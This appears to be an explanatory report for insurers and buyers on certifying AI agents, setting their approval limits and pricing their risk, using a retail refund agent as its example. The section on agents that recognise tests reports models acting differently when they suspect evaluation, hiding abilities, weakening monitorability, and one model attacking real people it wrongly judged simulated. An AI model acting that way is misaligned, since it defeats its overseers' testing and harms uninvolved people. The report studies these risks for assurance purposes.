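| Main subject | How an organisation manages its AI | How an organisation manages the risks of its AI | Cybersecurity of systems built on language models | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents |
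| Certificate available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability testing | Required, with no pass mark | Recommended, with no pass mark | Required, with no pass mark | Required, with pass marks |
| Treatment of invented answers | Not mentioned; a general duty to verify and validate | Recommended safeguards | A general check on outputs | Specific safeguards, plus tests the agent must pass |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Not known | Every quarter |

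An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that the refund agent's supplier has sensible policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its work. A well-run supplier can still sell a poor agent, so the buyer also needs test results for the product. NIST does not certify suppliers, so a supplier's claim to follow the NIST framework is its own account of its conduct. The claim may still be useful after an accident. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to favor the NIST framework over ISO 42001 when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, as they already do with NIST's cybersecurity framework.

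STAR for AI suits a buyer mainly worried about a breach of its data. Trout and colleagues judge its technical guidance as detailed as AIUC-1's, but STAR for AI has no specific control for agents that make things up.

AIUC-1 comes closest to covering what an underwriter of autonomy wants to know, because it applies to particular agents and requires them to pass tests. However, it requires more work from the supplier, and its rules keep changing. It also has no controls for the companies that provide the underlying model or the cloud service, so an insurer with a thousand certified policyholders would still need to find out how many of them depend on the same model.

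### How AIUC-1 limits what an agent can do

An agent acts by sending instructions, known as tool calls, to other software. The refund agent makes a tool call when it instructs the payment system to return $60 to a customer's card. AIUC's response to the FSB lists the AIUC-1 controls for an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool.

Control D003.1 covers which tools the agent may use and how the system validates each call. The retailer might let the agent use the refund tool but not the payroll tool, and have the software reject any refund larger than the original order. D003.2 covers limits on the rate or size of transactions, and D003.3 covers records of the tool calls. Under D003.4, a person approves sensitive actions. An assessor then tests the agent under D004.1 by trying to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions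 outside its job.

AIUC describes human approval as a supplemental control that applies "where selected", so an agent could presumably hold a certificate even if no person ever approves a refund. One argument for allowing this is that software enforces a refund cap consistently, whereas people get tired. However, a cap cannot be used to judge whether a customer deserves a $60 refund. An insurer whose price assumes that a person checks every refund above $500 has to ask about that check separately and see the setting that enforces it.

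AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the numbering and wording of these controls can change during a one-year policy. A contract that refers to "D003" should specify the version, and the buyer should check that the certificate covers that version.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. It also employs three of the people who wrote the comparison above, including the lead author, Cristian Trout. The comparison discloses this, applies the same criteria to all four standards and lists AIUC-1's disadvantages. But it gives weight to pass marks, technical detail and frequent updates, which AIUC-1 was built to offer. AIUC-1 would have looked weaker if the comparison had given more weight to international recognition or to independence from the sale of insurance.

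Separate audit firms do part of the work. Schellman (2026), the first of these firms, collects the audit evidence and writes the reports, while AIUC does the testing. Sensiba (2026), another, says it reviews an agent's production code, configuration and logs. But AIUC accredits these firms, and the supplier chooses which one to hire. AIUC also helps applicants to pass. Sigman (2026), who works at Schellman, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC's staff identify gaps in an applicant's controls, help to close them and then run the tests, a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. This help probably makes agents safer, but it also means that AIUC tests controls it helped to improve.

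*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent critique, compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. That incentive to be strict is weaker if other insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC earns fees for certificates, though a run of bad claims would still damage AIUC's reputation.

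Outside bodies may supply some of the missing independence. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Accountants have long-standing rules on independence, but those rules would do little to make the tests independent if AIUC kept running them.

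A certificate's scope matters as much as its issuer. The critique notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier chooses which product to submit and with which tools. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to use insurance backed by AIUC-1. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that ElevenLabs' platform powers over three million agents at other companies. Those companies presumably give their agents different instructions and connect them to different systems, so the tests can't have covered every combination. A retailer that builds its refund agent on a certified platform should ask for the test report and check whether the tested agent could make payments. If it could not, the retailer should test its own version.

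### Driverless cars, where claims data exist

Driverless cars are the best example so far of insurers judging autonomy by real claims. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo, counts the liability claims from 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a person at the wheel. Other people bring these claims when they blame the car for damage or injury. The study compares them with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covers more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, and adjusts for where the cars operated.

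Human drivers would have produced about 78 property damage claims over the same distance, and Waymo had 9, a reduction of 88%. For injuries, the expected number was 26 and Waymo had 2, or 92% fewer. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with newer human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars than the average driver.

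The Waymo study is strong evidence, but its injury figure is imprecise. It rests on only two claims, so the true reduction could plausibly be between about 72% and 99%. Waymo employees helped write the study. The figures for human drivers are based on where they live, which is not always where they drive. 25.3 million miles is also too few to establish the rate of fatal crashes, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road.

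Insurers have begun to price cars on this basis. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that charges about half as much for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on, starting in Arizona and then Oregon. Lemonade uses data from the car to tell which miles the software drove. A driver who normally pays 6 cents a mile and covers 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them with the software on, would pay a mileage charge of about $42 instead of $60.

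Lemonade's discount is weaker evidence than the Waymo study. Tesla's software requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the lower price reflects the driver and the software together. Drivers may also use the software mainly where driving is easy, in which case it would have fewer claims per mile even if it were no safer than the driver. Similarly, if the retailer gives its agent the simple refunds and its staff the disputes, the agent's error rate could look better than theirs even if the agent is no more accurate.

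Insurers could make the comparison for cars because they had decades of claims against human drivers, measured per mile. Hardly any retailers know how often their clerks pay refunds they shouldn't. A company that plans to use an agent should therefore first measure its employees' error rate on the same kinds of cases. Otherwise, if the agent makes mistakes in 1% of refunds, nobody will know whether that is an improvement.

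### Agents that recognise a test

Waymo's evidence came from real journeys, but most evidence about AI agents comes from tests, and their underlying models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that notices a test could hide abilities that would worry the tester or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

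The 96% figure alone doesn't show that test results are wrong, because a model that always suspected a test, even in real work, would have no reason to behave differently during an actual one. The danger arises when models suspect a test more often in tests than in real work. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured this gap in six models by comparing a test of whether they respect warnings with similar real coding work. According to Infobae, in 57% to 84% of the test cases the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

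All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, apparently because they guessed wrongly about what the test was for. A model respected warnings 61% of the time when it correctly inferred that it was supposed to, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick.

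Test awareness can make an agent look either better or worse than it is, so an insurer cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment. A model that respects warnings 60% of the time in such a test might do so 70% of the time in real use, or 97%. The test still has some value for choosing between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

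Developers' published figures do not yet show how much a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That estimate would be more useful to an underwriter than the 43% figure.

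Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find out whether it has recognised a test, because it can do so without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Bad behaviour in a test should count against an agent even if the agent thought nothing was real. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agent that can mistake real people for part of a test may make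 the same mistake about a customer's bank account. The OpenAI study suggests that counting every such failure will sometimes make an agent look riskier than it is. Overestimating the risk usually costs an insurer less than underestimating it, because the insurer can lower the premium later but cannot recover a claim it has paid.

More realistic tests help for a while. The retailer should avoid customers called "Test User" and order numbers in perfect sequence. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, and each generation is better at noticing.

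The surest remedy is to collect evidence from real work while the agent has little power to do harm. For its first three months, the refund agent could recommend a decision on every real request while employees made the payments. At 550 requests a day, that would produce about 50,000 recommendations. Employees should decide a random sample of the requests without seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot sway them. Three months may include only a handful of serious fraud attempts, so the retailer would still need red teaming to learn how the agent handles them.

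## Calculating how much a system may do without approval

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent on 3,000 past requests, and the agent never refunds a customer who was not owed money. The agent may still make this mistake occasionally. The retailer can calculate how often this could plausibly happen, compare the likely loss with the cost of having someone check, and find the refund size above which checking is worth its cost.

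### The failure bound

A test with no failures is much stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. An agent that got one request in ten wrong would almost certainly fail at least once in 3,000 trials, but an agent that failed once in 100,000 requests would have a 97% chance of completing them all without a failure. The failure bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

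If the agent fails at a rate p, it gets a single trial right with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small rates the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials support a claim that the agent fails at most 0.1% of the time. To show that it fails at most once in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean trials, or 18 months of requests. The supplier would probably change the model before then, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.

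The 95% describes the test rather than the agent, and means that if the agent failed 0.1% of the time, a test of this size would show no failures about once in 20 attempts. A supplier that ran the test 14 times without saying so would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to show the insurer, so the insurer should ask to see every run.

When a test finds failures, the bound becomes the failure rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding so few. The 3 in the shortcut rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. Two failures in 3,000 trials therefore give a bound of about 0.21%, about three times the rate the retailer observed. The retailer would need about 6,300 trials in all, with no third failure, to bring the bound back to 0.1%. It can't repair the two faults and remove those failures from the count, because the repaired agent is a new version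 with no record yet.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to software that learns by trial and error, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one. For example, if the agent fails in 0.05% of trials, the retailer needs about 12,000 trials to show that the true rate is below 0.1%. If it fails in 0.08%, the retailer needs about 70,000, and improving the agent may cost less than running that many trials.

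### The review threshold

Let x be the value of a refund, K the cost of a review and c the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the agent acts alone and an error loses the full value, the retailer loses p·x per refund on average. A review prevents a share c of that loss, so it saves c·p·x and costs K. The agent should act alone as long as the review would cost at least as much as it saves:

c·p·x ≤ K, so x ≤ K ÷ (c·p)

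Suppose a review costs $4 in employee time, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the retailer uses its failure bound of 0.1% for p. The review threshold is then $4 ÷ (0.8 × 0.001), or $5,000. A $4 review would save 80 cents on average for a $1,000 refund and $8 for a $10,000 refund. If the retailer reviewed all 200,000 refunds in a year, it would spend $800,000 to prevent about $9,600 of losses.

The same costs and catch rate give these thresholds for other test results:

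| Trials | Failures | Failure bound | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | $500 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | about $3,200 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | about $2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | $50,000 |

As long as the results stay clean, each extra trial adds about $1.67 to the threshold. The retailer has little reason to continue to 30,000 trials, because its largest refunds are only a few thousand dollars.

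The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the failure rate that an approval limit implies. The insurer in the earlier example, which wanted a person's approval above $500, was in effect assuming that the agent might fail 1% of the time. The insurer may have other reasons for caution, but a retailer with 3,000 failure-free trials can reasonably ask what they are.

If reviewers caught only 20% of errors, the threshold would rise to $20,000, even though the agent would be no safer, because reviewing a smaller payment would no longer be worth the $4 cost. The formula shows only whether a review is worth its cost, so somebody still has to decide whether the agent should make such payments at all. Having the warehouse confirm that the parcel came back might prevent more losses than having a tired employee review the payment. The retailer also has to measure the catch rate, since a guess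 of 80% could be badly wrong.

Using the failure bound for p is deliberately cautious, because after 3,000 clean trials the true rate is probably well below 0.1%. A retailer that cared only about its average costs would use a best estimate instead. One standard estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a rate of 1 in 3,002 and a threshold of about $15,000. An insurer has good reason to prefer the lower threshold that the bound gives if too much freedom for the agent could cost the insurer far more than too little.

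The 95% is only a convention, and a threshold based on how much worse one error is than the other can replace it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds on whether the system is safe. If the harm occurs once in 1,000 uses, the regulator needs at least 9,204 clean tests, about three times as many as under the 3/n shortcut. If it occurs once in 10,000 uses, the regulator needs 92,097, which is out of reach of existing practice, according to the paper.

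### What could make the $5,000 wrong

The calculation assumes 3,000 independent test results. If the retailer ran 300 requests ten times each, it might have little more than 300 independent results, because an agent tends to get the same result when it repeats a request. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows this pattern in software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If the refund agent is similarly consistent, the ten runs of each request might count as one result, and the threshold would be $500.

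The number of independent trials can be hard to find in published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A 0% reported without a count is even less useful, because it could mean 0 out of 20, which is consistent with a failure rate of 14%, or 2 out of 500 rounded down.

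The test requests must also resemble the ones the agent will receive. Suppose the agent handles honest customers perfectly but pays one in ten fraudsters, and one request in 1,000 is fraudulent. It then fails once in 10,000 requests. If a trick spreads online and the share of fraud rises to one in 50, the agent fails once in 500, and the threshold falls from $50,000 to $2,500 although nobody has changed the software. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents, warns that the certificates depend on assumptions, untested by audits, about how well results carry over to another setting.

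The agent could also fail in a way nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing for such failures. The tester keeps drawing new inputs and updating an upper bound on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure, and can stop when the bound falls below a level chosen beforehand. The method accounts for this repeated checking, so the tester doesn't have to fix the number of trials in advance. But it assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and fraudsters who learn from each other violate that assumption.

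The $5,000 threshold also depends on the agent being as accurate with large refunds as with small ones. Large ones may well be harder, since the orders are more complicated and dishonest customers put more effort into them. Suppose 0.3% of requests exceed $1,000, and the agent gets 1% of these wrong but only 0.05% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.053%, for which the formula gives a threshold of around $9,400. For the large refunds alone, it gives $500, so a person should review all of them.

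Large refunds therefore need their own bound. A $5,000 threshold requires 3,000 error-free trials with refunds in the thousands of dollars. If the retailer could find only 600 such requests in its files, the bound would be 0.5% and the threshold would be $1,000. It could invent more requests, but these may lack whatever makes the real ones difficult.

The last assumption is that the retailer loses only the sum paid when the agent makes an error. Suppose that a wrong refund also brings bank charges, staff time and sometimes a complaint to a regulator, costing an average of $1,000. The retailer has to add this to x, so the threshold drops to $4,000. If the additional loss averaged more than $5,000, the agent could not pay even a $10 refund without approval. The calculation also covers only one payment, but a single fault can cause the same loss thousands of times in a day, so the retailer also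 needs a cap on total exposure.

The type of error also matters, because a wrongly refused refund may lose a customer, while a wrongly paid one loses cash. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar problem in self-driving cars, where a safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake for a real danger. It found that records which count failures without identifying their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. If the refund log records each failure only as "error", the retailer should classify them all before calculating anything.

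### Adding evidence from before the test

Testing alone becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, contains the classic calculation for self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (the 3/n shortcut again). That is about eleven times the distance in Waymo's claims study, and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover it.

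A Bayesian method can reduce the amount of testing needed by counting earlier evidence. It starts from a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. For the refund agent, the prior might draw on the agent's record at similar retailers or on tests of its previous version. The result is the probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%, given all the evidence. Most people wrongly think the 95% in an ordinary failure bound is this kind of probability.

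An optimistic prior can make the bound on the failure rate too low. A supplier might claim that its experience elsewhere is worth 27,000 trials without a failure. Adding 3,000 real ones would bring the total to 30,000 and the bound to 0.01%, whether or not the experience elsewhere was relevant. Even an honest assessor rarely knows enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate.

Safety engineers developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable answer. Earlier versions were for systems such as nuclear protection, where the tests had to be free of failures. The study extended the method to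 self-driving cars, whose tests include some failures.

For example, suppose the insurer accepts an 80% chance that the refund agent fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no more than 0.1%. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 0.1%, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. The odds that the agent is good enough start at 4 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009, because a good agent is slightly more likely to pass. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95%, after about 1,730 clean trials instead of 3,000.

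With an initial confidence of only 50%, the retailer would need about 3,270 clean trials, more than in the ordinary calculation. The method therefore reduces the number of trials only when the earlier evidence is strong. It also doesn't test the initial confidence. If the 80% was chosen to help sell the system, the result is unreliable, so an insurer should ask for the evidence behind that figure before looking at the arithmetic.

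Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor account for doubt about whether tests are independent by stating how likely it is that one failure makes the next more or less probable. Salako and Muhammad describe research that uses safe operation before a software change to support claims about the new version, if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. The refund agent's old record could then be used as evidence after an update, but it would go into the prior and not into the number of trials.

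### Why a benchmark average or a task length cannot set the limit

Suppose two agents both handle 99% of refund requests correctly. One fails only on orders in foreign currencies, so the retailer can send those to an employee and let the agent handle the rest. The other fails at random, so the retailer can't tell which refunds to check. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that average accuracy hides this difference, as well as the difference between a formatting mistake and a deleted file. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly, using measures such as consistency and how well an agent handles faults.

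If the agent can recognise its own difficult cases, the retailer could set a limit based on confidence as well as value. *READY or Not* (2026) scores each case and sends those below a cut-off to a human reviewer. It chooses the cut-off on one set of cases, then tests the fixed cut-off on 375 others, so that tailoring it to the test cases can't inflate the result. It then calculates a 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate, using only the cases that the agent kept. The procedure is sound, but 375 cases is a small sample. Even if the agent kept them all and made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.8%, which gives a review threshold of roughly $625.

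Other industries work to much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n shortcut, proving this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, so no benchmark average could come close to establishing it.

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts that an agent will succeed a given share of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the later Claude Mythos Preview at four hours at 80%.

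An agent with 80% reliability fails one time in five, so p is 0.2 and the formula gives the refund agent a review threshold of $25, less than half its average refund. At 50% reliability, the threshold is $10. METR's time horizon was never meant for this purpose, since its tasks are mostly software work, but a time horizon for refunds would have the same problem.

METR (2026) gives a formula for converting the 50% horizon, h, to a horizon at any success rate s: h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β), where β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. If the formula holds at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 19 seconds at 99% reliability and less than half a second at 99.9%.

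Those figures reflect the formula more than the model. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures strongly affect the fitted curve. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to around four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and the result would depend heavily on how it did the analysis.

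The published horizons are uncertain too. Metavert gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, and METR says its older set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needed judgement than on coding. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

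The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown a connection that would justify a buyer doubling an agent's limit whenever its horizon doubles.

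The figures are lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

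A clerk might decide a refund in three minutes, so the task is short by any of these measures. But an agent that fails on 1% of three-minute tasks should stop for approval at $500, while one that fails on 0.1% can handle refunds of up to $5,000 on its own. The retailer has to test its agent on refunds to know which limit applies.

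## Pricing single actions and capping total exposure

The $5,000 review threshold limits each refund but not their total. If fraudsters found a trick that fooled the refund agent every time, 550 requests for $4,900 each would cost the retailer about $2.7 million in a day, without any employee reviewing them first. The threshold also treats cash the same as store credit, which the retailer can cancel. To control such losses, an insurer or buyer needs a price for each action, based on how much harm would remain after any attempt to undo it, and a cap on the total across all agents.

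### Tail loss

Suppose one agent loses $1,000 every month through small mistakes, while another loses nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $100,000 in the remaining one. Both lose $1,000 a month on average, but only the second could bankrupt a small company. Tail loss, also known as CVaR95 or expected shortfall, captures this difference by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases, here the worst five months out of 100. The first agent's tail loss is $1,000, while the second's is $20,000 because one of its five worst months costs $100,000 and the other four cost nothing.

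A more familiar measure, value at risk, is the loss that a company will not exceed in 95% of cases. For the second agent it is zero, because the bad month happens no more than 5% of the time. Adding up the values at risk of separate agents can also understate their combined risk. If two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing $100,000 in a month, each has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses $100,000 is 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100,000.

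Tail loss avoids this problem. Each of the two agents has a tail loss of $80,000, and their combined tail loss is about $103,000, below the sum of $160,000. The tail loss of a group never exceeds the sum of its members' tail losses, even if they all fail together, so the sum is a safe upper limit as long as the individual figures are right.

### A budget for all agents together

An exposure budget caps the total amount that all of an organisation's agents together may put at risk in a period. Suppose the retailer sets a budget of $50,000 a day and counts every payment at its full value. On a normal day the refund agent pays out about $33,000. Another agent orders stock and may spend up to $10,000 at a time. If it has already spent $12,000 that day, an $8,000 order would bring the total to $53,000, so it has to ask a person, even though the order is within its own limit. In the $4,900 fraud,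 the agent would have to stop before the day's losses passed $50,000.

Counting every payment at its full value is simple but wasteful. The retailer can resell most of the stock it orders by mistake, so an $8,000 order puts less than $8,000 at risk. A better budget deducts an estimate of the loss left after the retailer recovers what it can.

### Scoring and pricing one job

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to estimate the loss from a single job. They start from its trace, the log of what the agent did, and rate each action on five factors. One is irreversibility, which runs from 0 for an action that changes nothing to 1 for one that nobody can undo. The others are how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when in the job it happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The score is:

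score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four factors)

The score multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero even if it is uncertain and touches thousands of records. By default, irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for editing a file whose old versions are saved, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for completing a payment and 1 for permanently deleting something. The weights of the other factors depend on the field. In finance, half the weight goes to how clearly the cause can be traced in the log, because disputes over claims and regulatory responsibility matter most there.

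In one example, a coding agent takes ten steps to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. Eight steps, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the live database without a trial run scores 0.621. The method combines the average score with the score of the worst actions and converts the result into a 22% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

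The premium then adds a charge for tail loss, which the example puts at $18,327:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × tail loss + $50 = $12,324

The extra 5% and the $50 cover the insurer's costs and margin. The tail charge pays for the capital the insurer must hold in case of an unusually large loss.

Two of the example's figures look wrong. If there is a 22% chance of a loss that averages $29,200, the worst 5% of cases are all losses, so they must average at least $29,200, not $18,327. The 22% is based only on the database update, but the paper's stated settings call for averaging the worst fifth of the actions, which here means two. Averaging both would lower the chance of a loss to about 13%. Correcting both errors gives a premium of about $12,800, which is close to the published figure only because the errors nearly cancel out.

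Few companies would pay $12,000 to insure one database update, especially when the paper puts the cost of an engineer's review at $80. Xu and colleagues therefore add a rule to intervene when doing so would reduce the expected loss by at least the cost of intervening. The review threshold follows the same reasoning, but this rule uses an estimate for the particular job instead of one failure rate for all refunds. The $80 review is worthwhile if it prevents as little as 1.3% of the expected loss. In the example, an alarm stops the agent if the chance of a loss exceeds 15% and the next action's irreversibility exceeds 0.5. The agent completes eight steps without interruption, and the alarm stops it just before it changes the live database.

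### Pricing a loss does not prevent it

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated jobs for four types of customer. A flat price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Pricing each job by its customer, task and trace cut the error to $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000. Low-risk customers would soon cancel, leaving the insurer with those who are expensive to insure.

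The $569 figure makes the method look better than it would be in practice. The simulation created each trace from the job's true failure rate plus a little noise, so the traces were unusually informative. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score was only modestly better than chance at predicting which tasks would fail (0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Another test used 1,000 real coding traces to compare ways of deciding when to step in.

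| Policy | Share of jobs with an intervention | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price the risk but never intervene | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Intervene when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

Better prices alone did not reduce tail loss, because a premium only determines who pays for it. The cost-based rule reduced tail loss by 72%. It matched the AI panel with little more than a third as many interventions. It also did better than a list of dangerous tools, which stops a harmless deletion in a test folder as readily as a deletion in a live database.

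The dollar amounts in these results come from scenarios based on public incidents, not from insurance claims. An expert who checked 300 of the traces accepted 295 of the method's labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that the amounts are right. The comparison also favours the cost-based rule, because it chooses jobs using the same loss estimates that are used to measure the result, while the AI panel didn't have those estimates. The amount of loss that an intervention prevents is also an assumption, and real reviewers might miss more. The ranking of the policies is therefore more believable than the 72% figure.

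Charging for tail loss helps the insurer survive. In simulations without this charge, premiums covered the claims in fewer than 5% of portfolios. A charge of 0.3 times tail loss, as in the database example, raised this to 23.8%, and a charge equal to the full tail loss raised it to 79.8%. But higher premiums drive customers away. At the highest charge, only 51.5% of the simulated jobs were worth insuring if the agent acted alone. This rose to 67.5% when the insurer could require the best available intervention, so some review can make an otherwise uninsurable agent insurable.

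### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable jobs. The refund agent has such a role, but a general assistant that might both book flights and rewrite payroll software does not.

Their statistical argument is that the number of past jobs an insurer needs to price a new one grows with the number of features that could affect the loss. If the refund agent takes at most ten steps and the insurer records five features of each, there are at most 50 features. An agent with no limit on its tools or steps has no such maximum. This argument shows when an insurer has enough data to price a job, but it does not prove that a general agent is impossible to price. They accept that software could compress such an agent's behaviour into a manageable set of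 features.

Their better argument is that a role makes the contract clearer by listing the activities the policy covers. If a compressed score put a job in an expensive category, a claims adjuster could not check why, and the customer could not tell which activities were covered. A role is also close to an operating envelope, so a buyer who has already defined an envelope has done much of the work an insurer needs.

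### Seven classes of action and a reserve

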